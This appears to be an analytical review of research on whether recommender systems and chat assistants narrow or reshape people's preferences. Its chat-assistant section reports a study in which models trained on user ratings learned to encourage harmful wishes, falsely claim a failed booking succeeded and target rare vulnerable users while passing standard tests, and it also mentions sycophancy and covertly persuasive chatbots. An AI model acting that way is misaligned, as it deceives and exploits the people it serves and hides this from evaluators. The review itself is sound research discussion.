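Users who see an article less than one unit from their own belief move towards it. If the article is further away than that, they move in the opposite direction. A user at −0.5 moves right after seeing an article at −0.2, but further left after seeing one at 0.8. The more of a platform's articles users have clicked on, the more they trust it and the easier they are to move. They prefer articles close to their own beliefs, and may leave if they see too many that they don't click on.

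Sparr tested five recommenders on the same 1,000 simulated users, giving each user up to 500 recommendations. One recommender was a hand-written rule that tried different kinds of articles for the first 25 recommendations and then always showed the kind with the highest click rate.

| Recommender | What earns it reward | Recommendations clicked | Users who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Doesn't learn | 17% | 100% |
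| Hand-written rule | Doesn't learn by reward | 61% | 20% |
| Ordinary | Any click | 60% | 15% |
| Polarising | Clicks on far-left or far-right articles | 59% | 18% |
| Depolarising | Clicks on the three middle categories | 51% | 23% |

The polarising recommender pushed users into two groups near −0.8 and 0.8. It first showed moderate users mildly partisan articles, which built trust, and then extreme ones. It lost nearly half of the users who started in the centre. The depolarising recommender gathered users into three groups near the middle.

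Sparr regards the lost clicks and users as a strong argument against deploying such systems. The argument is much stronger against the depolarising recommender than against the polarising one, whose click rates were only one or two percentage points below the best and which lost fewer users than the hand-written rule. An operator with a political aim might accept those losses.

The hand-written rule is more relevant to Russell's claim. It does no planning to change users, yet their beliefs ended up in seven narrow ranges. This is probably because Sparr's articles come in seven categories, and under the formula above, a user who sees only one category drifts towards the middle of it. Users' beliefs also clustered under the ordinary recommender. In this model, people within each group become more alike as a side effect of being shown what they already click on. That follows from the assumption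 that nearby opinions attract users, just as the deliberate polarisation in the other simulation follows from the assumption that opposing opinions repel them.

### Ratings that move towards the prediction

The clearest evidence that a recommender's output can make people's answers more predictable comes from laboratory experiments on ratings. Many services display a predicted rating, such as "we think you'd give this four stars", before someone watches a programme. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013) reports three experiments that tested whether seeing the prediction influences the rating people give afterwards. In two of them, people watched television programmes and rated them immediately. In one of these two, some viewers saw the system's real prediction, some saw it raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, and a control group saw no prediction.

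Viewers' ratings moved towards the displayed prediction, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The effect grew in proportion to how far the researchers had shifted the prediction. It also depended on how reliable viewers thought the system was, so they weren't simply echoing any number they had just seen. The effect was not always symmetrical. In the first experiment, artificially low predictions lowered ratings, but artificially high ones did not significantly raise them.

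Because the effect is roughly linear, we can write it as:

reported rating = unaided rating + λ × (prediction − unaided rating)

Suppose λ is 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration. A viewer who would have given three stars sees a prediction of four and reports 3.3. The system records an error of 0.7 stars instead of 1, so displaying the prediction reduces the measured error by 30%. This is the performative effect described earlier, and it doesn't require the system to have a plan or long-term objective.

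The recommender may then learn from the altered rating. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) found that correcting the ratings afterwards works badly, most likely because the strength of the anchor varies between users and items. It recommends preventing the bias when collecting ratings. Changing the display helps only partly. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested seven designs in *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, and none removed the bias completely.

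It is less clear that anyone's taste changed. The 2013 paper describes the system's rating as an anchor for a "constructed preference", in line with research on how people form preferences while answering. A viewer may remember the programme as better because the system predicted four stars, or may be unsure what three stars means and use the prediction as a guide. Telling these apart would require checking whether the same viewer later chose to watch more programmes of that kind.

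### Narrower listening and more similar shopping

If recommenders simplify people's wants, each person's consumption should become less varied. If they homogenise people, different people's consumption should become more alike. Two large field experiments measured both, and their results differ.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz et al., 2020) reports an experiment on Spotify that randomly assigned users to receive podcast recommendations based either on their own music listening or on what was popular in their demographic group. Users with personalised recommendations streamed about 29% more podcasts. Each person's streams were 11.5% less varied on average, although streams across the whole group were 6% more varied.

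Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar (2019), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed an experiment on a large North American retailer's website with more than a million users. They compared shoppers who saw "customers who bought this also bought" recommendations with shoppers who saw none. The recommendations concentrated overall sales on fewer products, but individual shoppers did not necessarily buy a narrower range, and in some cases bought a wider one. The recommendations helped individuals explore, but led similar people to the same products.

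| Experiment | Comparison | Variety within each person | Variety across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify podcasts | Personalised against popular recommendations | Lower | Higher |
| Online retailer | Recommendations against none | Not necessarily lower, sometimes higher | Lower |

Part of the difference arises because personal suggestions were compared with a list of popular podcasts. Such a list gives everyone in a group much the same suggestions, so personal ones are bound to look diverse beside it. The Spotify result fits the earlier point that personalisation weakens the pressure to make people alike but not the pressure to simplify each of them. It doesn't show that either pressure was present, because a recommender that only found out what each person liked would produce the same pattern.

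Both experiments measured what people consumed. Holtz and colleagues also found effects on streams from parts of the app that the experiment had not changed, so the recommendations influenced what people looked for by themselves. Listeners could have developed a new taste, or they could equally have found a programme and gone back for the next episode.

### Why popular items get more popular

Popularity bias helps explain the retailer's result. A recommender's data about an item comes from the people who have seen or bought it, so it has the most data on items that are already popular. Those items also appear in more shopping baskets, so a system that looks for items bought together is more likely to suggest them. These suggestions lead to more sales and more data, while an obscure item that might have suited the customer remains little known.

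This can happen between items that people like equally. Suppose a film service has shown each of two films to ten people, and six watched film A while four watched film B, although half of all viewers would watch each film if shown it. A recommender that always picks the film with the higher observed rate now shows only A. With more data, A's rate settles near 50%, but B's stays at 40% because the service no longer shows it. The recommender returns to B only if A's observed rate falls below 40% by chance early on.

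The viewers' tastes haven't changed, since half would still watch film B if someone showed it to them. As a side effect of the recommendations, they have less information and so choose from a narrower range of films. Occasionally showing B to find out more about it would fix this.

People add to the effect by following one another. In an experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006), more than 14,000 people chose among unknown songs on a website. Some were divided into eight separate groups and could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. Seeing the counts made people's choices within a group more alike, so the most popular songs took a larger share of downloads. It also made it harder to predict which songs would become popular, because different songs took off in different groups.

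### Feed algorithms and political attitudes

Russell's own example was politics, where the evidence has changed considerably in recent years. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta ran a set of large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one, they gave over 20,000 users on each platform a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one for three months. People spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, reports that reducing posts from politically like-minded sources also left polarisation unchanged, as did reducing reshared posts.

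These experiments took an algorithm away from people who had used it for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both adding and removing the algorithm. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Because 24% of participants had previously used the chronological feed, the researchers could observe what happened when some of them were assigned to the algorithmic one.

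Among the roughly 1,200 people who started on the chronological feed, switching on the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted an index of views on policy and current news by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. With the algorithm, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% without it. Switching the algorithm off for the other participants had no comparable effect, which matches the Meta results. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards each party.

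The asymmetry probably arose because the algorithm had changed whom people followed. It showed more conservative posts and more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer from news organisations. Participants who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in a chronological feed as well. Gauthier and colleagues estimate that those participants' chronological feeds contained about 60% more posts by conservative accounts as a result. So a null result from switching an algorithm off doesn't show that it never had an effect. However, the two groups had chosen their original feeds and may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

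This is good evidence that a deployed algorithm changed behaviour, information and some attitudes. It is harder to say whether the algorithm changed preferences in a deeper sense, because someone who reads more criticism of an investigation may come to oppose it while caring about the same things as before.

The experiment also doesn't show that users became more predictable. The algorithm raised the share of participants who called the Trump investigations unacceptable from 19.6% to 25.2%, which raised an outsider's uncertainty about a random participant's answer from 0.71 to 0.81 bits. Answers became more varied because some participants moved towards the minority view. A platform that knows each user well might still predict individual answers better, but the experiment didn't test this.

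Researchers can also push attitudes by changing the ranking. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 US election. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and another did the same while moving down insults and moral outrage. Two replaced political posts with ones that challenged party stereotypes or would interest both parties, and the last added news from credible sources.

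Averaged over all five, an index of hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Stray and colleagues compare this with an average increase of 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades, and with the 2.1-degree reduction that Piccardi and colleagues achieved on X in ten days. There was no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party, or support for political violence. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

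The effects on use bear on Russell's argument. If people keep clicking because of extreme views, rankings that reduce hostility should make them use a platform less. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. These changes are small, and they may reflect the appeal of the posts themselves as well as any change in the users. At most, they suggest that platforms can keep users engaged without polarising them.

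### Outrage today and clicks next year

A myopic recommender cannot give up clicks now to make a user more profitable later, but it may still show people extreme content because that content attracts clicks immediately. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users by Ziv Epstein and colleagues, who compared the values users reported with the posts in their feeds. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that agreed with them. The researchers attribute this to people engaging with posts that anger them, which the algorithm treats as interest. If so, the algorithm is failing to learn what people value, which can happen without any change in the people themselves.

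A commenter on the forum post *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?* proposed a useful test of Russell's claim. If extreme political content did not make people's views more predictable, would training still produce a recommender that shows as much of it? The commenter guessed that it would, because such content also gets clicks in the short term. The test is close to Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploiting user tampering. Epstein's findings make the guess more plausible, but nobody appears to have run the comparison on a real platform.

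Some platforms have deployed recommenders that look further ahead than the next click. Kasirzadeh and Evans point to Facebook, whose engineers described a reinforcement-learning system called Horizon in 2018 and used it to decide which notifications to send. In 2019, Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google described a recommender trained by reinforcement learning that was in production on YouTube.

However, a recommender trained with reinforcement learning does not necessarily learn to reshape its users' tastes. The YouTube system added up rewards over a period of hours. That can favour a video that leads to a longer session, but a change in political outlook that takes months would fall almost entirely outside the period. Sparr notes that a recommender with a much longer horizon would struggle to learn the effect of a single recommendation, because the effect is small, may appear much later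 and is obscured by other influences on the user. One remedy Sparr mentions, developed by Martin Mladenov and colleagues, is to repeat the same kind of recommendation many times so that its effect becomes large enough to learn from. Progress of this kind would make recommenders better at serving users over the long run and also better at finding out how to change them.

The evidence is much stronger for some of the four parts of Russell's claim than for others. Recommenders change what people see and do, and X's algorithm modestly shifted some political opinions. There is little evidence that recommenders make people more predictable. Ratings move towards displayed predictions, and personalised podcast recommendations narrow what each listener streams, but the political experiments didn't measure predictability. An objective that counts clicks over a long enough period can reward changing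 users, if they respond roughly as they do in the simulations. There is no good public evidence that a deployed recommender has learned to make users more predictable *because* this earns it more clicks later.

A platform could test this last part directly by randomly assigning users to a next-click recommender or a long-horizon one for a year, then showing both groups the same random selection of items for a week. It could then train a new model separately on each group's data from that week, using equal amounts of data. If the model predicted the long-horizon group's clicks better, the longer horizon would have made those users more predictable. Repeating the random week some months later would help show whether the change had lasted.

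## Chat assistants and the narrowing of what people say and want

A recommender influences people through the items it selects, while a chat assistant writes its own text and so can also ask questions, argue and flatter. Users often rate its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and companies can train on these ratings without paying annotators. This training rewards a model for whatever earns users' approval, which may include changing what they want.

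### Training for a thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already behaved safely in almost all of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. After each round, the researchers trained the model on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then used the new version in the next round.

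| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the failure | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a first step, such as trying smoking | The good experience that followed the harmful choice | Leave out the drawbacks so that the user takes the step |
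| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds, and Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also developed it. In the therapy and political settings, the model mostly gave users what they already wanted. The advice setting is closer to a manipulation shortcut because the user starts out undecided and the model pushes them towards a choice that leads to better ratings later in the conversation. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

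They then made the therapy setting more realistic by adding users who preferred honest advice. Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from hints in their background, such as being gullible, and behaved well with everyone else. If good advice earns one point from an ordinary user and nothing from a vulnerable one, and harmful encouragement does the reverse, then giving everyone good advice earns 0.98 points on average. Giving each group the advice it rewards earns 1, so training still favours exploiting the vulnerable users even though they are rare.

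This kind of targeting doesn't show up in average scores. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

The fixes had mixed effects. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved the model's test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying and more often steered users away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps of conversation, which in theory should favour more elaborate manipulation. Training became unstable, and the model was not significantly more harmful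 than with one or two steps.

Those 2024 results came from small models and simulated users. Developers who trained on real users' reactions have since reported similar but milder problems. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained partly to earn "Love" reactions, which people often give to friendly farewells. In the most aggressively trained version, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said it repeatedly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users too much, and said a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably contributed.

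*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes training chatbots already in public use, concludes that models that predict users' reactions are unsuitable as a direct training reward. One reason, again, is that users tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They also rarely click it when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, so the reward favours long answers over questions. In the dinner example, an assistant had more reason to nudge the diner when asking questions carried a penalty, and thumbs-up data can create such a penalty unintentionally.

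*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several user behaviours over several periods instead of a single reaction. Developers can then see which behaviour a model is exploiting and penalise it. This could catch the farewells, but only if one of those behaviours reveals the problem.

### When people and models learn from each other

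Assistants may also narrow opinions without being rewarded for it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe a loop in which models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to users, and then learn from users who have heard them. Users treat the model as an independent source, although its answer already includes their own opinion, so they count the same evidence twice.

In their mathematical version, N − 1 people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. People keep making noisy measurements of it. The AI system combines everyone's current estimates and reports the result, and people combine this report with their own measurements. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI system gives to people's reports and λ₂ the weight that people give to the AI system's. Each time confidence passes from the AI system to the people and back, it is multiplied by:

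(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If the result is below 1, the echoes fade and new measurements lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so early errors determine where the group ends up. With 100 people, both weights need to be only slightly above 0.1. Everyone then becomes certain of a false answer, and more evidence doesn't correct it. (This describes beliefs about facts. Tastes have no correct value, so for them the comparable worry is that they become fixed too early.)

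The researchers also ran simulations in which GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. An "authority", played by the same model, read all their opinions and announced a summary, and the simulated people then updated their views. Opinions on all four topics converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. The group was initially divided on the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, with an average near 0.5, but its average rose to around 0.9 after 200 rounds. This shows the loop can work in language as well as in equations. The simulations are weak evidence about people, because the researchers told each simulated person how much to trust the authority.

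To study real users, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broader groups above. To measure diversity, they picked pairs of concepts and found the smallest branch containing both. A large branch means the two have little in common. The score runs from 0, when all concepts are identical, to 1, when they are unrelated. The scale is logarithmic, so in a tree of a million concepts, a set would score 0.5 if the smallest branch containing each pair held 1,000 concepts.

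The main analysis measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics and religion. Over the year, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. The trend also turned downwards at all three of the website's model version changes that had enough data to check. A separate analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity. Diversity fell after version changes on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

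Qiu and colleagues use the release dates because other influences, such as gradual changes in who uses the site, should not shift abruptly on the same day. But a new version differs from the old one in many ways. It may be better at certain tasks, which changes what people use it for, or it may answer differently, which changes their follow-up messages. Either could reduce diversity even if the new version had learned nothing from users' earlier opinions. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occur. They suggest randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

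### Essays that lose their differences

Experiments on writing show more directly how assistants make people's work alike. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly chose 55 of them to have access to GPT-4o-mini, which they could use as much or as little as they liked. The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the group without the model. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result. Light users wrote essays similar to those of people without the model.

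Heavy users had chosen to rely on the model, so they may already have cared less about the question. A second part of the study avoids this problem. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021 and then revised after expert feedback. Three language models revised the same first drafts using the same feedback. The students made small changes in various directions, while the models made larger changes that pushed the essays in a common direction, even when told only to correct the grammar. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. A model asked to fix the grammar dropped the "perhaps" and added "until we can implement them efficiently".

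The effect depends on what researchers measure and what they ask the model to do. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 student essays in three ways. Variation in how the essays held together fell by 70–78%, but the range of perspectives widened. More specific instructions also made the depth of argument more varied instead of less. No students took part in the rewriting, so the study can't show whether their thinking changed.

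*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays written entirely by models with essays people contributed to 195 *New York Times* debates. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of those from five models. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Some human writers discussed religious purification or the futility of trying to control life's messiness. The newspaper invited these writers, presumably in part because they disagreed, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary people.

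Asking each model for a varied set of essays raised its share of unique arguments to between 45% and 82%, but a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct human arguments. Together, the five models produced 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made and 67.8% of those that only one person had made.

Kim and colleagues also tested six automated evaluators, including two reward models trained on human preferences. All six tended to prefer essays with common arguments to essays with unique ones, although one of the comparisons was not statistically significant. Developers use reward models like these in training, so training for approval may contribute to the sameness even when nobody rewards it directly.

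Advice could have a similar effect on decisions. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, gave three models 5,728 personal dilemmas from Reddit and asked them to choose between two options in each. All three tended to favour exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. If many people follow such advice, their lives may shift in the same direction, but the study did not measure what users did.

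### One assistant for everyone, or one each

If a shared assistant pulls everyone towards the same style, giving each person their own might prevent it. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, work out when this helps. They represent a writing style as a set of probabilities for features such as word choices and sentence structures. Let rᵢ be the style that author i prefers, qᵢ the style of the assistant they use, and λ the strength of its pull, from 0 to 1. The author's writing settles at:

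pᵢ = (1 − λ)rᵢ + λqᵢ

If everyone uses the same assistant, its style cancels out when we compare two authors:

pᵢ − pⱼ = (1 − λ)(rᵢ − rⱼ)

When λ is 0.5, the writers' texts differ half as much as the styles they prefer. Retraining the shared assistant on its users' writing changes the style everyone moves towards, but the writers end up just as far apart.

A personalised assistant also learns from its own user. Let ρ be the share of its feedback that comes from this user, with the rest coming from everyone's writing. The difference becomes:

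pᵢ − pⱼ = [(1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)] × (rᵢ − rⱼ)

| Share of feedback from the assistant's own user (ρ) | Difference that survives when λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 2/3 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% |

In the last row, the assistant ends up writing exactly as its user prefers, so its pull no longer changes anything.

Letting writers choose how far to adopt a common style may not preserve diversity. Thejaswi and colleagues show, in a simplified model in which writers share an assistant, that they conform more than is best for the group. A writer who adopts the common style gains clarity but makes everyone else's writing less distinctive.

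All this assumes that preferred styles never change, which may not hold when people use an assistant for years. Suppose instead that authors slowly come to prefer the way they already write. Whenever λ is above 0 and ρ is below 1, their writing is more alike than their preferences are, so their preferences move closer together, which makes their writing more alike again. In the long run the differences disappear. Partial personalisation only delays this loss, and the assistant has to learn from its own user alone to prevent it.

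Personalisation also has risks. Qiu and colleagues warn that it may replace one large echo chamber with a small one for each user. Their formula gives some reassurance, because an echo chamber with a single user requires λ₁ × λ₂ to be above 1, which means that at least one of them, the user or the assistant, must trust the other's reports more than their own. But the model that Williams and colleagues trained was personalising its replies when it singled out the vulnerable 2% of users.

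### Has anyone's mind changed?

Most of these studies measure text. A model may write an essay that takes neither side, and the author may not care enough to change it, even though their own opinion is the same as before. To find out whether assistants change people, researchers have to question the same people before and after they use one.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. For comparison, a second chatbot discussed unrelated topics.

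| Acts | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Only the persuasive conversations had a significant effect, and people rated the two chatbots as equally convincing. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the differences between the last two columns are not statistically significant. The chatbot's effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts was limited and inconsistent.

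Because the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, it also narrowed each person's range of judgements. Among the 26 people whom it pushed in both directions, the gap between the acts they had judged harshly and those they had judged mildly shrank from 4.3 points to 2.3 over the two weeks. Some of this narrowing might have happened anyway, since extreme answers tend to become more moderate when people answer again. The comparison ratings can't rule this out because their average was already close to the middle. Teng and colleagues report that separate analyses did rule it out.

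These results and earlier experiments imply that chatbots can change some people's minds when instructed to. In the earlier experiments, GPT-4 weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories and, when it had personal information about its audience, out-argued human debaters. These studies don't show whether assistants also change people's minds in ordinary use, without such instructions.

The best evidence on whether chat assistants change what people want concerns whom they want to talk to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI system, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Talking to the AI system made people more willing to choose one next time, even if they had originally wanted a human. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people had short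 daily conversations with an AI system. Their preferences shifted from discussing personal matters with people towards discussing them with AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

This is a change in a stated preference over weeks of use. But these people may have found an option that suited them, like the viewer who discovers a cookery channel. The study also doesn't show that their wants became fewer or easier to predict.

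Other studies have followed users for weeks to examine dependence and social life. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had people chat with Replika, a companion app, for 21 days and invited them to another survey four weeks later. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) ran for five weeks and asked people whether they relied on AI for important decisions or had become attached to it. Heavy reliance might narrow what people want, but measuring reliance doesn't show whether it has.

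None of these studies rewarded a model for making its users more predictable. The advice setting of Williams and colleagues comes closest. The model there learned to make an undecided user much more likely to take a particular step, which may also have made the user easier to predict. But it was rewarded for good ratings, whether or not they came from more predictable users.

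## Which preferences should count when a person changes

Forbidding an AI system from changing people at all is the simplest way to stop it from making them more predictable, but the ban would block a maths tutor as well as the burger adverts. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that chooses the order of maths exercises so that students learn more. Its whole purpose is to change what students believe. People can also ask for influence, for example by telling a recommender to get them more interested in mathematics.

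Therapy and argument change people's preferences too. Therapy clients often want to stop wanting certain things, and someone who hears a good argument for giving up meat may no longer want to eat it. An AI system that avoided all such changes could also do harm by keeping people as they are. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, an abstract by Ammann, therefore says that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

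### Predictable by agreement

People also make themselves more predictable on purpose. Suppose a diner who picks among four dishes at random promises a friend to order ramen on Friday so that they can share it. The friend's uncertainty about Friday's order falls from two bits to almost nothing because the diner has changed what they will do. Conventions make whole populations more predictable, as when all drivers keep to one side of the road. A habit, such as eating the same breakfast every day, makes one person more predictable and saves them from having to decide each time.

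Some philosophers believe that human cooperation depends on people making one another more predictable. Cooperation is usually explained by people's unusual skill at working out what others think, but Zawidzki (2026), in *What Is Mindshaping?*, doubts that inference alone is enough. What a person does depends on everything they believe and want, so any behaviour fits endlessly many states of mind. Machines face a similar difficulty when inferring preferences from behaviour, as Mindermann and Armstrong's proof shows. Zawidzki's answer is mindshaping, in which people make one another easier to interpret by becoming more alike through imitation, teaching, shared norms and the stories they tell about themselves. They also regulate their own behaviour to fit roles that their community understands.

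The idea is an old one. *Mindshaping*, Huebner's (2013) review of Zawidzki's book on the subject, begins with Nietzsche's claim that people could make promises only after a long process had made them "regular, and accordingly predictable".

Mindshaping and the manipulation shortcut both lower uncertainty about people by changing them, but they differ in who takes part and who gains. When two friends learn to keep their promises, each becomes easier for the other to predict, and both can make plans they could not have made before. In the burger example, only the diner becomes easier to predict, and the assistant benefits.

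Mindshaping isn't always benign, though. Children don't consent to their upbringing, and Zawidzki counts theories of ideology from Marx to Foucault among the idea's ancestors. The theory is also open to dispute. Cognition and Culture's *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?* lists three conditions for it: mindshaping must shape minds and not merely behaviour, it must not depend on mindreading, and it must make mindreading possible. The second, which Zawidzki calls the main challenge, is hard to satisfy because a teacher who has no idea what a pupil is thinking will struggle to shape the pupil's thoughts. But the argument that mindshaping can be benign requires only that people do shape one another in this way, whichever ability came first. If they do, a rise in predictability can't by itself show that anyone has done something wrong.

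### Who steers the change

Ammann proposes looking at how a change came about instead of what the person ends up wanting. In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, she treats a change as illegitimate when something seriously impedes the person's ability to direct and correct it.

She illustrates this with people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds jazz dull but suspects he is missing something, so he listens to it for weeks until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love jazz. Both acquire the same taste, so the taste can't explain why Elsa's case is troubling. Finley's case is less clear. A recommender keeps showing Finley videos about jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Nobody forced Finley to change, but Finley didn't set out to, and the recommender may exploit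 compulsive habits.

The two burger assistants described earlier, one scored over a year and one scored meal by meal, can be compared with a third that follows instructions:

- The yearly assistant promotes burgers without telling the diner why.
- The meal-by-meal assistant has no such plan, but habit slowly narrows the diner's taste.
- The requested assistant orders a burger every weeknight unless the diner says otherwise, because the diner is tired of choosing and has told it to.

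The requested assistant passes Ammann's test, but the yearly assistant fails because the diner can't correct a process they don't know about. The meal-by-meal assistant is close to Finley's recommender, since the diner could ask for curry on any evening but has less and less reason to think of it. The test has to apply early in such a process, because once the diner's taste has fully narrowed, they may be free to change course but no longer want to.

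The two halves of the test can also conflict. Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, directed that change herself, but her plan works only if she can't easily reverse it. A reader of Ammann's essays made the same point by describing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. Ammann found the objection somewhat persuasive but kept her test. She accepts that it will rule out some good changes because she thinks giving it up risks much worse outcomes.

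### When a score replaces a value

Some people narrow their own values without anyone steering them. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a relative's long holiday in Europe with two friends who had Fitbits. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that step counts mattered more than the opera or dinner.

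Nguyen defines value capture as what happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that presents simplified versions of them, usually as numbers, and the simplified versions come to dominate their reasoning. Grades, citation rates and likes can all become dominant in this way. They have an advantage over vaguer values because they are easy to state, both in private thought and when people justify themselves to others. Nguyen thinks values should suit a particular person and community, and that people whose values have been captured take theirs "off the rack" instead.

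Ammann uses Nguyen's related account of value collapse to explain why people may not recover. What people value affects what they notice. An explicit measure sharply defines what counts, so they pay less attention to everything else, including signs that the measure has left out something they care about. Students who watch only their average grade may not notice that they are losing their curiosity. Ammann grants that numbers are useful for comparing and combining information, but she worries that AI systems will optimise harder for whatever people have already written down. For instance, an assistant that suggests hobbies to match a person's existing values will filter out hobbies that could have given them new values.

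The original burger example isn't value capture by Nguyen's definition, because the diner's taste narrows without any simplified measure entering their thinking. It would be value capture if the app displayed a "taste match" score and the diner began ordering burgers to keep it at 100%. The assistant's predictions would then improve without any adverts, and the diner would have chosen every meal freely. Ammann's test might miss this, because the only thing keeping the diner from ordering curry is that they don't want the score to drop. Nguyen's definition doesn't cover the hidden promotions in the original example, but it may apply better to the assistant's engineers, if they set out to feed people well and now judge every change to the app by its prediction accuracy.

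### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues reviewed definitions of manipulation and found that they draw on four ideas. None of the four is easy to apply.

A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward during training. This requires a causal path from the system's actions, through the person's state, to its reward. An incentive isn't enough for manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. It isn't necessary either, since a system that acts at random could manipulate someone by chance.

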